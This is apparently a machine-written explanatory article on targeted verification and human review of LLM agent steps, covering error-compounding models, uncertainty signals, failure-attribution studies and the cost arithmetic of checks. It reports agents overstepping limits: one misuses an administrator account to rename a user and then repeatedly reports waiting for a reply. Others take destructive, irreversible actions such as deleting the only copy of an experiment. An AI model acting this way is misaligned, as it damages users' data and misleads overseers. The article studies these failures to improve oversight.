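# Targeted checking of AI agents: spending verification, sampling and human review on uncertain or high-stakes steps

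## Agent runs, steps and the ways of checking them

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and the means to act on it. The model writes some reasoning, picks an action (such as a command, a click or a message to a colleague), receives the result and repeats the process until it stops. Each round is a *step*. The full sequence of steps on one task, from instruction to final result, is a *run*, or in much of the research literature a *trajectory*. When a run goes wrong, a few steps are often responsible. *Targeted checking* applies extra computation, automated verification or human attention only to steps that look uncertain or where a mistake would have serious consequences. *Uniform checking* gives every step the same check, or checks steps at random at a fixed rate.

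*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run by an agent in a simulated software company. The agent was told to get the location of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat, then clone the repository (copy it to the agent's own machine) and start a server. A competent run might take seven steps: log in to the chat, find Alex Turner in the directory, send the question, read the reply, clone the repository, start the server, and confirm that the server responds. The agent logged in with an administrator's account, but then it opened the user administration page, renamed that account "Alex Turner", and sent its question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for an answer. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, without the agent cloning the repository.

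Only two of those 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who checked only those two could have stopped the run before the waiting began. A step like these, whose correctness largely decides whether the run succeeds, is called a *critical step*. Critical steps are easier to identify in hindsight, but even then researchers can disagree about which wrong step was the decisive error, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run.

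Reading everything an agent does becomes harder as its work gets longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of coding agents inside the company, reports that their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts the company's figures in the agents' favour and still finds 80% success only on tasks of around 16 minutes. Many organisations keep agent runs short. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

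### The multiplicative model and where it misleads

The usual explanation of why long runs fail is a multiplication. If a run needs N steps, all of them have to be right, and each succeeds independently of the others, then

P(run succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

where pᵢ is the chance that step i is correct. With the same p throughout, this becomes p to the power N. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step run with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and falls below one half at 69 steps.

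*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that halving a small error rate about doubles the length of run an agent can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p, an agent completes H steps with probability s = pᴴ, so H = ln s / ln p. An agent with 99% step accuracy therefore has a 50% chance of completing a run of about 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.5% extends that to about 138. The derivation assumes that step accuracy is constant, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, and all three assumptions fail in practice.

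An agent with 99% accuracy at every step completes a 100-step run 37% of the time. An agent with 99.9% accuracy on 97 steps and 74% on the other three has the same overall success rate. Making the three weak steps perfect would raise the second agent's success rate to 91%, while making any three steps perfect would raise the first agent's only to 38%. The case for targeting depends on real runs resembling the second agent's and on someone being able to tell which steps are weak.

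The independence assumption fails too, and the direction of the resulting error is less obvious. Imagine an agent that never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, and it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with the 37% expected if errors were independent. OpenAI's numbers show a similar pattern. If failures arrived at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimates 35%. The two groups of tasks surely differ in more than length (success ran from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems), and such variation between kinds of work explains much of what looks like an accumulation of chance errors.

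*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether multiplying single-job success rates predicts how often a chain of jobs succeeds. It used chains of up to 20 linked jobs on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading, and ran 19 models on the jobs both singly and in chains. Multiplying the single-job rates predicted that 41% of the 20-job chains would succeed. In fact 74% did, or 61% counting two further chains that no model completed. *APIFlow-Bench* gives two reasons for the gap. A model that copes with the early jobs in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones, and the grader did not require every intermediate result. The second reason may explain much of the gap, because the median successful run on a 20-job chain made only 14 tool calls, fewer than one per job, so the agents were typically not performing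 20 separate jobs in a row.

Even weak dependence between steps can make the product of their probabilities a poor estimate of a run's reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) derives a bound on the gap between that product and the run's true reliability. For 20 steps that each have a 90% chance of success, a correlation of about 0.13 between each step's success and the success of all earlier steps pushes the bound above 1, so it no longer rules out any possible gap.

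Dependence between steps can also make errors more likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. In an older experiment with SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Wang and colleagues, who collect several such results, warn that hard tasks produce both early and late errors, so earlier errors may explain only part of the decline.

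The multiplication leaves out repair. Wang and colleagues sketch a model in which a run has three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and failed for good. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 3%, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 5% or returns to clean with probability r. After 100 steps, about one run in ten has avoided permanent failure if r is zero, and about six in ten have if r is 25%. The parameters are illustrative, but in this model checks can help in two ways. Vetting a step before it takes effect lowers the 3%, and finding an error afterwards raises r.

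*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently from step to step as a baseline to test against, not an established law. According to the survey, it is more plausible that runs either go well or derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

### Signals and how to score them

Prediction needs a signal, some number available while the run is still going. The one that recurs most often is token entropy. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

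H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The sum runs over all candidate tokens, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Suppose the agent has typed "git" and the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "clone" and 0.01 each to "pull", "fetch" and "status". The entropy is 0.24 bits. If the agent instead has to name the recipient of a message and the model assigns 0.25 to each of four colleagues, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. A rule that flags anything above 1 bit would flag the recipient but not the command. A step usually contains many tokens, so a scheme has to reduce their entropies to one number, such as the mean or the highest. Entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are. A model can therefore assign 0.97 to the wrong colleague and produce a *confidently wrong step*, an incorrect step on which the uncertainty signals are low.

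Four measures describe how good a signal is, and they can be explained with one table of invented counts. Suppose agents take 1,000 steps, 50 of them wrong, and a rule flags 100 of the 1,000.

| | Wrong steps | Correct steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, here 30 of 100, or 30%. *Recall* is the share of wrong steps that the rule flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Both depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors and usually raises more false alarms.

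*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the signal across all thresholds. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.0. If the signal had only the two values in the table, flagged and not flagged, its AUROC would be 0.76.

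*Calibration* is how well the probabilities a signal reports match what happens. Among the flagged steps, 30% are wrong, and among the others, about 2%. A signal that reports error risks of 30% and 2% for the two groups is calibrated. One that reports 90% and 10% flags the same steps, with the same precision, recall and AUROC, but is badly calibrated. Calibration matters when people weigh the risk of an error against the resources a check requires.

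A respectable AUROC can hide two problems. The first is low precision when errors are rare. If errors were ten times rarer, at 5 in 1,000, and the signal were just as good, the rule would flag 3 wrong steps and about 73 correct ones. Recall and AUROC would stay the same, but precision would drop to 4%. The second problem is that the AUROC may mostly compare runs of different tasks. This was true of almost every pair behind the reported figure in one pooled data set on predicting failed runs that Wang and colleagues discuss. Early in a run, the signal's ability to separate good from bad attempts at the same task was close to chance. Such a signal mostly identifies hard tasks, which is useful but does not help anyone find the bad step.

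### What a targeted scheme consists of

Every targeted scheme combines a signal, a threshold, a check and a rule for handling steps that fail the check. The signal and threshold together form the *trigger*, which determines whether a step is checked.

The signal can measure stakes instead of uncertainty. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, record the computing resources, money and risk involved in each event in a run. They treat the three as independent because deleting data takes few tokens but can do irreversible damage. Renaming the account in the chat example also took few tokens despite the risk. A trigger based on stakes would flag any change to the user directory, even if the model's uncertainty was low.

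A *check* is any extra effort spent on a step. In resampling, the simplest kind, the model produces the step again from the same context, and disagreement between the attempts counts as a warning. Voting takes several samples and picks the most common action. Neither helps much if the model makes the same mistake every time. A *step verifier* is a model or program that scores a single step for correctness, and a model trained for this is called a *process reward model*. Tests check the step against the environment, for example whether the code compiles, the server responds, or the account that received the message belongs to the person named in the task. Human review adds judgment and authority, and is normally the scarcest of the five.

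How much a check can find depends on what it looks at. A verifier that reads only the agent's account of a run misses whatever the agent missed. In the chat example, it would have read 81 times that the agent was waiting for a reply, which is sensible after sending a message. Checking who had received the message would have exposed the error. Human reviewers can also miss errors by checking the wrong things. In a controlled study of 36 participants overseeing a coding agent, which Wang and colleagues cite, reviewers were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

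After a failed check, the system can discard the step and sample another, return to an earlier point in the run and continue differently, pass the step to a stronger model or a person (*escalation*), or stop. This response gets less attention than what triggers the check, and may deserve more. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems under a written protocol. In 31% of the runs something had flagged a deviation, but no response removed it. A warning is therefore not enough by itself, though the finding does not show that responses never work, because a sample of failures leaves out errors that agents caught and repaired. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, since it does not undo outside effects such as the loss of an old account name. Repeating an action can also do harm. In UndoBench, a recovery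 test that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated outside effects in 53% of trials. Actions that change the outside world therefore have to be checked before they are taken.

Whether such schemes are worth building depends on whether anyone can identify critical steps in advance, using only what is available at that point in the run, and whether targeted checking beats uniform checking at the same cost. In the invented table, checking 100 steps at random would find about 5 of the 50 errors, while the trigger finds 30. This doesn't settle the second question, because computing the signal may also cost money, the same money might buy a cheaper check on all 1,000 steps, and the 20 errors that the trigger misses may include the ones that make the run fail.

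## Which steps decide whether a run fails

### Correcting one step

A mistake in a failed run is usually defined as decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, assuming that everything before it stayed the same and the rest of the run proceeded correctly. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out this definition for Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents.

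The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then wrote to the wrong colleague made two mistakes that pass the test. The run could have succeeded if the agent had searched the directory instead of renaming the account. It could probably also have succeeded if the agent had still renamed the account but written to the real Alex Turner, though this would have left a mislabelled account behind. The rule selects the renaming because it came first.

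Which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the later actions become correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, because correcting it leaves no mistakes in the run. Annotators instead pick the mistake they judge serious enough to make the run fail. The alternative to assuming that later actions are correct is to restore the run to the chosen step, correct it and let the same agent continue. Agents sample their outputs, so this experiment measures a success rate. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses such replays to search for minimal corrections that turn a failure into a success.

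A replay can also succeed by luck. In one set of mathematics runs, *MASIF* (2026) reports that replaying the original step without correction rescued 42.1% of failures. To account for this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore the run, make the proposed correction and count how many of five continuations succeed. They then do the same with the agent's original action and credit the correction with the difference in success rates. On 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop, corrections proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points over replaying the original action. This score rewards any step where a correction works, whether or not it is the earliest. Replay is harder with teams of agents. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, point out that changing one step alters later prompts, tool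 results and coordination, so different replays may identify different causes of the failure.

### When no single step qualifies, or several do

Suppose an agent calculates a refund wrongly and also sends it to the wrong customer. Either mistake is enough to fail the task, so a test that corrects only one step at a time would not identify either as a cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each correction adds over every order in which the corrections could be made. Here, each correction makes the run succeed only when it comes second, which happens in one of the two possible orders, so each mistake gets half the blame.

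Sometimes correcting any one of several steps would have prevented the failure, and which step to blame is a matter of convention. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model compare how directly each mistake explains the failure. In its example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. *DeFA* selects step 16. People who follow different rules could name different steps even if they agreed on everything that happened in the run.

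Experts disagree even when they follow the same instructions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators mark the steps responsible for failure in 289 runs, and found that they differed in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements arose because the annotators had different ideas of a sensible approach. An annotator who expects an agent to search the web first will fault it for starting with code, while another will not. The paper concludes that several answers can be valid at once. The annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled them by discussion, which gives each run one answer but doesn't show that no other answer was reasonable.

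Some failures have no turning point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this by restarting a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs. At each point they estimated

V(hₜ) = P(success | the run up to step t, and the remaining step budget)

On a failed run, V starts at the agent's normal success rate on the task and ends at zero. Shen and colleagues call the failure a cliff if a single drop accounts for at least half of that decline, and erosion otherwise. They also mark a point of no return, after which the upper confidence limit on V stays at or below 15%.

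They built these curves for 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run, and asked four judge models to name the first mistake in each run. Of the judges' 162 labels, 107 (66%) marked steps where the agent's chance of success did not fall, and only seven matched the step with the largest drop.

The 66% figure may overstate how many labels were wrong, because V falls only when an action is worse than what the agent usually does at that point. If an agent misreads a requirement on nearly every attempt, its chance of success is already low before the misreading and barely changes after it, even though correcting that step might make the run succeed. Small drops are also easy to miss, because with 16 continuations on each side of a step and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18. However, the labels were a poor guide to when to abandon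 a run and start a new one. Doing so at the point the curves indicated raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while doing so at a judge's label lowered it slightly.

For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and one in each run was the critical error. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% stayed in place without affecting anything. In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two but never used the count. Even if a checker flagged every local error correctly, most of its effort would still go to errors that did not decide the outcome.

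### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of what happens once an agent goes wrong. It covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 of computer use through a terminal, 565 of software engineering and 102 of data analysis in biology. The software and terminal agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the collection became TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs that tests whether models can find mistakes.

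The annotators called a step an error if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first such step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two people's agreement on its location was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For at least the biology runs, the annotation screen showed a language model's suggestions, which may have raised agreement.

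Among runs with a first mistake, 30.5% still solved the task. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6% it kept going without correcting it. The recovery rate depends mostly on the mix of tasks, as software agents recovered in 72% of runs and terminal agents in 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback from tests, which expose errors that the agent's reasoning missed and confirm repairs. Noticing the mistake made little difference. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed it, and terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. These comparisons are less certain than the recovery rates because language models judged whether an agent had noticed.

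Errors also cluster:

| | Next step wrong, after a correct step | Next step wrong, after a wrong step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 |

Rahman and colleagues take these ratios as evidence that one error makes the next error 11 to 14 times more likely. Here too, hard tasks must account for some of the increase. The percentages also imply that streaks of wrong steps average only about two steps, after which the agent's actions look reasonable again even if the damage remains. About 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that the annotators marked correct, so checking only the end of a run would reveal little.

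Language models sorted 6,967 mistakes into root faults, which start a problem, and cascades, which follow from an earlier mistake. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were root faults, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes, such as false assumptions and wrong diagnoses. Reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes. Two judge models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were root faults (kappa 0.64), but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that a trigger that responds to failed commands will fire often, and usually after the real mistake. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed web search in which the agent that reports no results is blamed, although an earlier agent had written too narrow a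 query.

The annotators found no first mistake in 588 of the failed runs (43%). Rahman and colleagues describe these as diffuse failures that build up over several weak decisions. Some may instead contain an error that nobody spotted, or may have failed because the agent could not get information it needed. The figures for recovery and awareness exclude these runs.

### Finding the mistake in a finished run

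Rahman and colleagues gave six judge models complete runs from TRAVERSE and asked them to find the first mistake. The best score was 26.8% on failed software runs, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% on terminal runs, from GPT-5.5. On the much shorter biology runs, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised GPT-5.5's score from 22% to 49% on software runs and from 32% to 54% on terminal runs. That may be accurate enough for debugging a run, but detecting a mistake three steps late is too late for a system that has to stop an action before it takes effect.

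Newer judges still disagree about which step decides whether a run fails. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which belong to the same model family, named almost the same steps. Among judges outside that family, the pair that agreed most often named the same exact step in only 21 of 57 runs.

Rahman and colleagues consider it far easier to tell whether a run contains an error at all, but their best judges barely beat one that flags every run. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs. Flagging every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%, because about half of the software runs and three quarters of the terminal runs in the benchmark had failed. The judges also differed in how readily they flagged errors. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but 39% of the runs it flagged had not failed.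 Claude Opus 4.6 caught just 32% of failures.

Training on labelled runs seems to help. Rahman and colleagues built Scout, a verifier that labels every step of a run as correct or incorrect, from an open model with four billion parameters. Scout learned first from analyses that Gemini 3 Flash wrote after being given the correct labels, then by reinforcement learning on its own analyses. Over 90% of the steps in the training data were correct, so a model that called every step correct would be right most of the time. To avoid rewarding this during reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues scored Scout on failed runs by multiplying the share of correct steps it recognised by the share of wrong steps it caught, which gives zero if it calls every step correct. A smaller part of the reward depended on judging the run as a whole correctly.

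In the reported tests, Scout located first mistakes better than the large judges, including in biology runs, a field absent from its training. It was also used to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing with Scout gave 90.2% success, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the choosing. The gain over a single attempt amounts to seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, Scout's choices reached 78.0%, compared with 75.6% for Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for the best single agent in the comparison. On the biology tasks, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Scout makes these choices by reading whole attempts and estimating which one is correct, so it doesn't catch errors in time to fix them, and the rejected attempts add to the cost.

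Qi and colleagues concentrate on long runs. Existing diagnostic methods do worst on these, with accuracy falling from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on the longest. Their system, TrajDebug, searches in stages for the critical error. It keeps the step under inspection in full and compresses the distant history. It records an error only if it can quote both the agent's mistaken claim and the instruction or observation that contradicts it. It then follows each error forward to see whether the agent repaired it and what effect it had. A language model chooses the critical error from those that left a lasting effect or used up more than half of the run before the agent repaired them.

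On the longest runs this kept accuracy above 20%. For 86 failed software runs averaging 120 steps, TrajDebug found the labelled step in 21 cases, compared with 15 for the best model given the run directly. For 400 customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, it found 211, compared with 210. Tracking what happens to errors later in a run therefore seems worthwhile mainly when runs are long. Qi and colleagues also gave the diagnoses back to the agent and let it retry its failures, which raised average success from 78% to 89%, compared with 85% for general self-reflection. Neither figure measures how many tasks a plain retry would have rescued, which is worth checking given *MASIF*'s 42%.

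Labelling the bad steps by hand is slow. The three annotators of Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOAP, which learns from failed runs without these labels. An open model converts each step into a vector, and a singular value decomposition finds the main directions of these vectors. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour. A step that fits a chosen group of them poorly gets a high error score S.

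The step with the highest score is often a consequence of the mistake, such as a string of failed retries after a wrong click. SOAP therefore passes some of the score back to earlier steps:

final score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) averages the scores of later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step i as it processes them, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much B(i) counts. With a nine-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the labelled step in 34% of the hand-built systems' runs in Who&When, compared with 22% for the best alternative using the same model. The test set held only 29 runs, so SOAP succeeded on about ten and the alternative on about six. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose the method's settings, including γ, so it is not wholly free of labels.

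### Why spotting an error beforehand is harder

SOAP's correction uses later steps, and TrajDebug's depends on whether the agent repaired each error. Neither is available when the agent is about to act. Someone watching live also doesn't know whether the run will fail. Who&When contains only failed runs, so there is always a mistake to find. The data behind Scout includes both good and bad runs, and 1,088 of its 74,739 steps (1.5%) were first mistakes. At that rate, a rule as good as the one in the previous section's hypothetical table would be right in only about 11% of its alarms.

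In tests that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, a judge that read each run step by step and stopped at the first mistake it saw did better on four of five data sets than a judge given the whole run. The relevant step may be harder to find in a long transcript. But all of these runs had failed, so the tests couldn't measure how often the step-by-step judge would stop a successful run by mistake.

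Canale and Soulis compared hindsight and live supervision on the same failures. In hindsight, a model saw the whole run, knew the run had failed and could correct any step. Live, it saw the run only up to the next irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and could replace one such action per run. The live test also included 25 successful runs and penalized every interruption. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models in hindsight but the worst of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower live than in hindsight on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was one of the two best live supervisors. Part of Sol's drop may come from having fewer places to intervene, but the change in ranking suggests that skill at explaining failures is a poor basis for choosing a live supervisor. Uncertainty signals and verifiers that act during a run also lack hindsight.

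### Irreversible actions in successful runs

A definition based on failed runs leaves out harmful steps in runs that succeed. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent completed the project, and the run counted as solved.

A safety audit of agent runs found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Only 3 to 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them. But even one such action can cause a loss that exceeds the value of the task and can't be repaired later.

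Better detection of mistakes would not be enough to prevent unsafe actions. The annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because they judged each step by whether it advanced the task. A check for irreversible harm has to examine what an action would destroy or change, even when the action helps to finish the task. A fixed list of dangerous commands is a weak substitute, since a keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

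## When a check is worth its cost

Every check takes computing time, money or someone's attention, and some checks replace a correct step with a wrong one. A check is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a step is wrong with probability p, and an error left in place causes a loss L. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. A check costs c and repairs an error with probability r. It also overturns a correct step with probability h, which causes a loss D. With the check, the expected loss is

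c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)hD

This is smaller than pL when

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × h × D

A check is worth running only if the probability of an error, times the chance that the check catches and repairs it, times the loss avoided, exceeds the cost of the check plus the expected harm of overturning a correct step.

Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, use a version of this rule to decide when an agent should ask a second model, the critic, for advice. In the same symbols, their condition is p > c/(rL), which is the rule above with h set to zero, although they acknowledge that the critic sometimes suggests a wrong action. The missing term may matter. In one of their tests, calling the critic at every step gave 62.0% success, compared with 78.3% for calling it selectively, and the cost of the extra calls can't explain a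 drop in success. The size of the harm is unclear, because another table gives 74.8% for what appears to be the same every-step setup.

### A run of 20 steps

In a hypothetical run of 20 steps, 18 ordinary steps each have a 0.5% chance of error, and two critical steps each have a 15% chance. Errors are independent, and any uncorrected error makes the run fail. Without checks, the run succeeds with probability 0.995¹⁸ × 0.85², or about 66%.

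A check that repairs 80% of errors cuts the error rate from 15% to 3% on a critical step and from 0.5% to 0.1% on an ordinary step. The table shows how often the run succeeds, first with checks that never overturn a correct step and then with checks that overturn 2% of correct steps, each time causing the run to fail.

| Steps checked | Harmless checks | Checks that overturn 2% of correct steps |
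|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Two at random | 68.4% | 65.7% |
| One critical, one ordinary | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Both critical | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| All 20 | 92.4% | 62.1% |

When checks are harmless, a check on a critical step raises the success rate by about 9 percentage points, and a check on an ordinary step raises it by about a quarter of a point. Two checks on critical steps therefore give three quarters of the gain from 20 checks. If the checks are also free, it is still worth running all 20.

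Checking every step is now worse than checking none, because a check can overturn a correct step. A check lowers an ordinary step's chance of being correct from 99.5% to 97.9%, but raises a critical step's from 85% to 95.3%. With a 2% chance of overturning each correct step, 20 checks on 20 correct steps would overturn at least one about a third of the time. *E-valuator* (2025), a statistical method for turning a verifier's scores into alarms, is useful here because it limits the chance of wrongly flagging a successful run at any point, not just the rate of false alarms per step.

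The break-even error rate follows from the rule. If checks cost nothing and a wrongly overturned step does as much damage as an uncorrected error, a check helps when

0.8p > 0.02(1 − p)

which means p > 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. In general, the break-even rate is (c + hD)/(rL + hD). If each check in the example also cost 1% of the value of a successful run, the break-even rate would rise to about 4%.

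A trigger is useful if it separates steps with error rates above the break-even rate from steps below it. In the invented table of 1,000 steps used earlier to explain precision and recall, 30% of the flagged steps and 2.2% of the others were wrong. At a break-even rate of 2.4%, only the flagged steps are worth checking. Even when errors were ten times rarer and only 4% of the flagged steps were wrong, those steps would still be worth checking. Low precision is tolerable if checks use few resources and rarely do harm. A signal that sorts steps into groups with error rates of 8% and 30% is informative but useless as a trigger here, because both groups are worth checking.

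The 62% figure depends heavily on the assumption that rejecting a correct step ruins the run, as might happen if a critic substituted a wrong action of its own. If the system instead resamples the step until the check accepts an attempt, a false rejection only adds a retry. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the overhead of such retries when the verifier accepts some wrong steps and rejects some correct ones. In the 20-step run, a verifier that accepts 98% of correct steps and 20% of wrong ones would leave error rates of about 3.5% at the critical steps and 0.1% at the others. Checking every step would then give 91% success, with less than one retry per run on average. This assumes that new attempts err independently of the rejected ones and that the check happens before the step takes effect.

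The same arithmetic can be used to choose between a cheap check and a better one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives the condition for a mathematical model of agents passing work to one another. Upgrading is worthwhile if the extra cost is no more than the increase in the catch rate, times the probability of an error, times the loss it would cause. In the 20-step run, replacing a check that repairs 50% of errors with one that repairs 80% adds about 3.5 percentage points at a critical step and 0.1 at an ordinary one. An expensive verifier could easily be worth using at the critical step but not at the ordinary one.

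### Why uncertainty alone is the wrong trigger

Every error in the 20-step run had the same consequence, so the best steps to check were those with the highest error rates. Real steps also differ in their stakes. If the same check is available at every step and rarely harms correct steps, the rule ranks steps by p × L, where p is the probability of an error and L is the stakes.

Suppose an agent handling a complaint has a 30% chance of writing a poor search query, which wastes $1, and a 2% chance of sending a $500 refund to the wrong account. A check costs $1 and repairs 80% of errors. Checking the query saves 24 cents on average, and checking the refund saves $8. A rule based on uncertainty alone would trigger a check on the query but not on the refund.

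The stakes also depend on whether the agent would have recovered without help. Rahman and colleagues found recovery rates of 72% for software agents and 19% for terminal agents. If those rates held for a particular step, an error there would reduce the expected value of a software run by 28% and that of a terminal run by 81%, so the same check would be worth almost three times as much in the terminal run.

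One way to estimate stakes is to cause errors on purpose. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for running agent workflows, inserts faults at individual operations, measures how much they affect the final output, and uses the results to decide where to place verifiers. This suits workflows laid out before the work begins, but is harder with an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

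*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two decisions with the same uncertainty but different stakes. An agent has a customer's address in its memory, stored 60 days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If it is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than an occasional misdelivery. If it is about to send something valuable, it should check first. A score computed from the memory alone would be the same in both cases.

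Higher stakes don't always favour a check, because the agent can also decline to act. Take the recorded confidence at face value, so that the address is wrong with probability 28%. Suppose that cancelling the shipment costs $20, and that a lookup costs $2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The best decision then depends on the cost of a misdelivery:

| Cost of a misdelivery | Best decision |
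|---|---|
| Below about $34 | Ship without checking |
| About $34 to $411 | Check, and ship only if the lookup confirms the address |
| Above about $411 | Cancel without checking |

The last row follows from the lookup's errors. Even after the lookup confirms an address, there is a 4% chance that the address is wrong. If a misdelivery costs $411, shipping still has an expected loss of $17, only $3 less than cancelling. The lookup confirms the address about two thirds of the time, so it saves $2 on average, which is what it costs. For anything more valuable, the agent needs a more reliable check or should refuse to ship. A perfectly reliable lookup at the same price would be worthwhile however high the stakes.

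### Information value and metareasoning

These thresholds rest on a principle from Howard's 1966 information value theory, that information is worth getting only if it could change a decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues show what goes wrong without this condition. Suppose an agent will ship the parcel whatever the lookup returns. Some results would raise its estimate of the risk and others would lower it, but averaged over all possible results, the expected loss from shipping stays the same. The lookup therefore isn't worth doing, however much uncertainty it removes.

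Under this rule, the value of a check depends partly on how the agent responds to it. Even a correct warning has no value if it doesn't change what the agent does.

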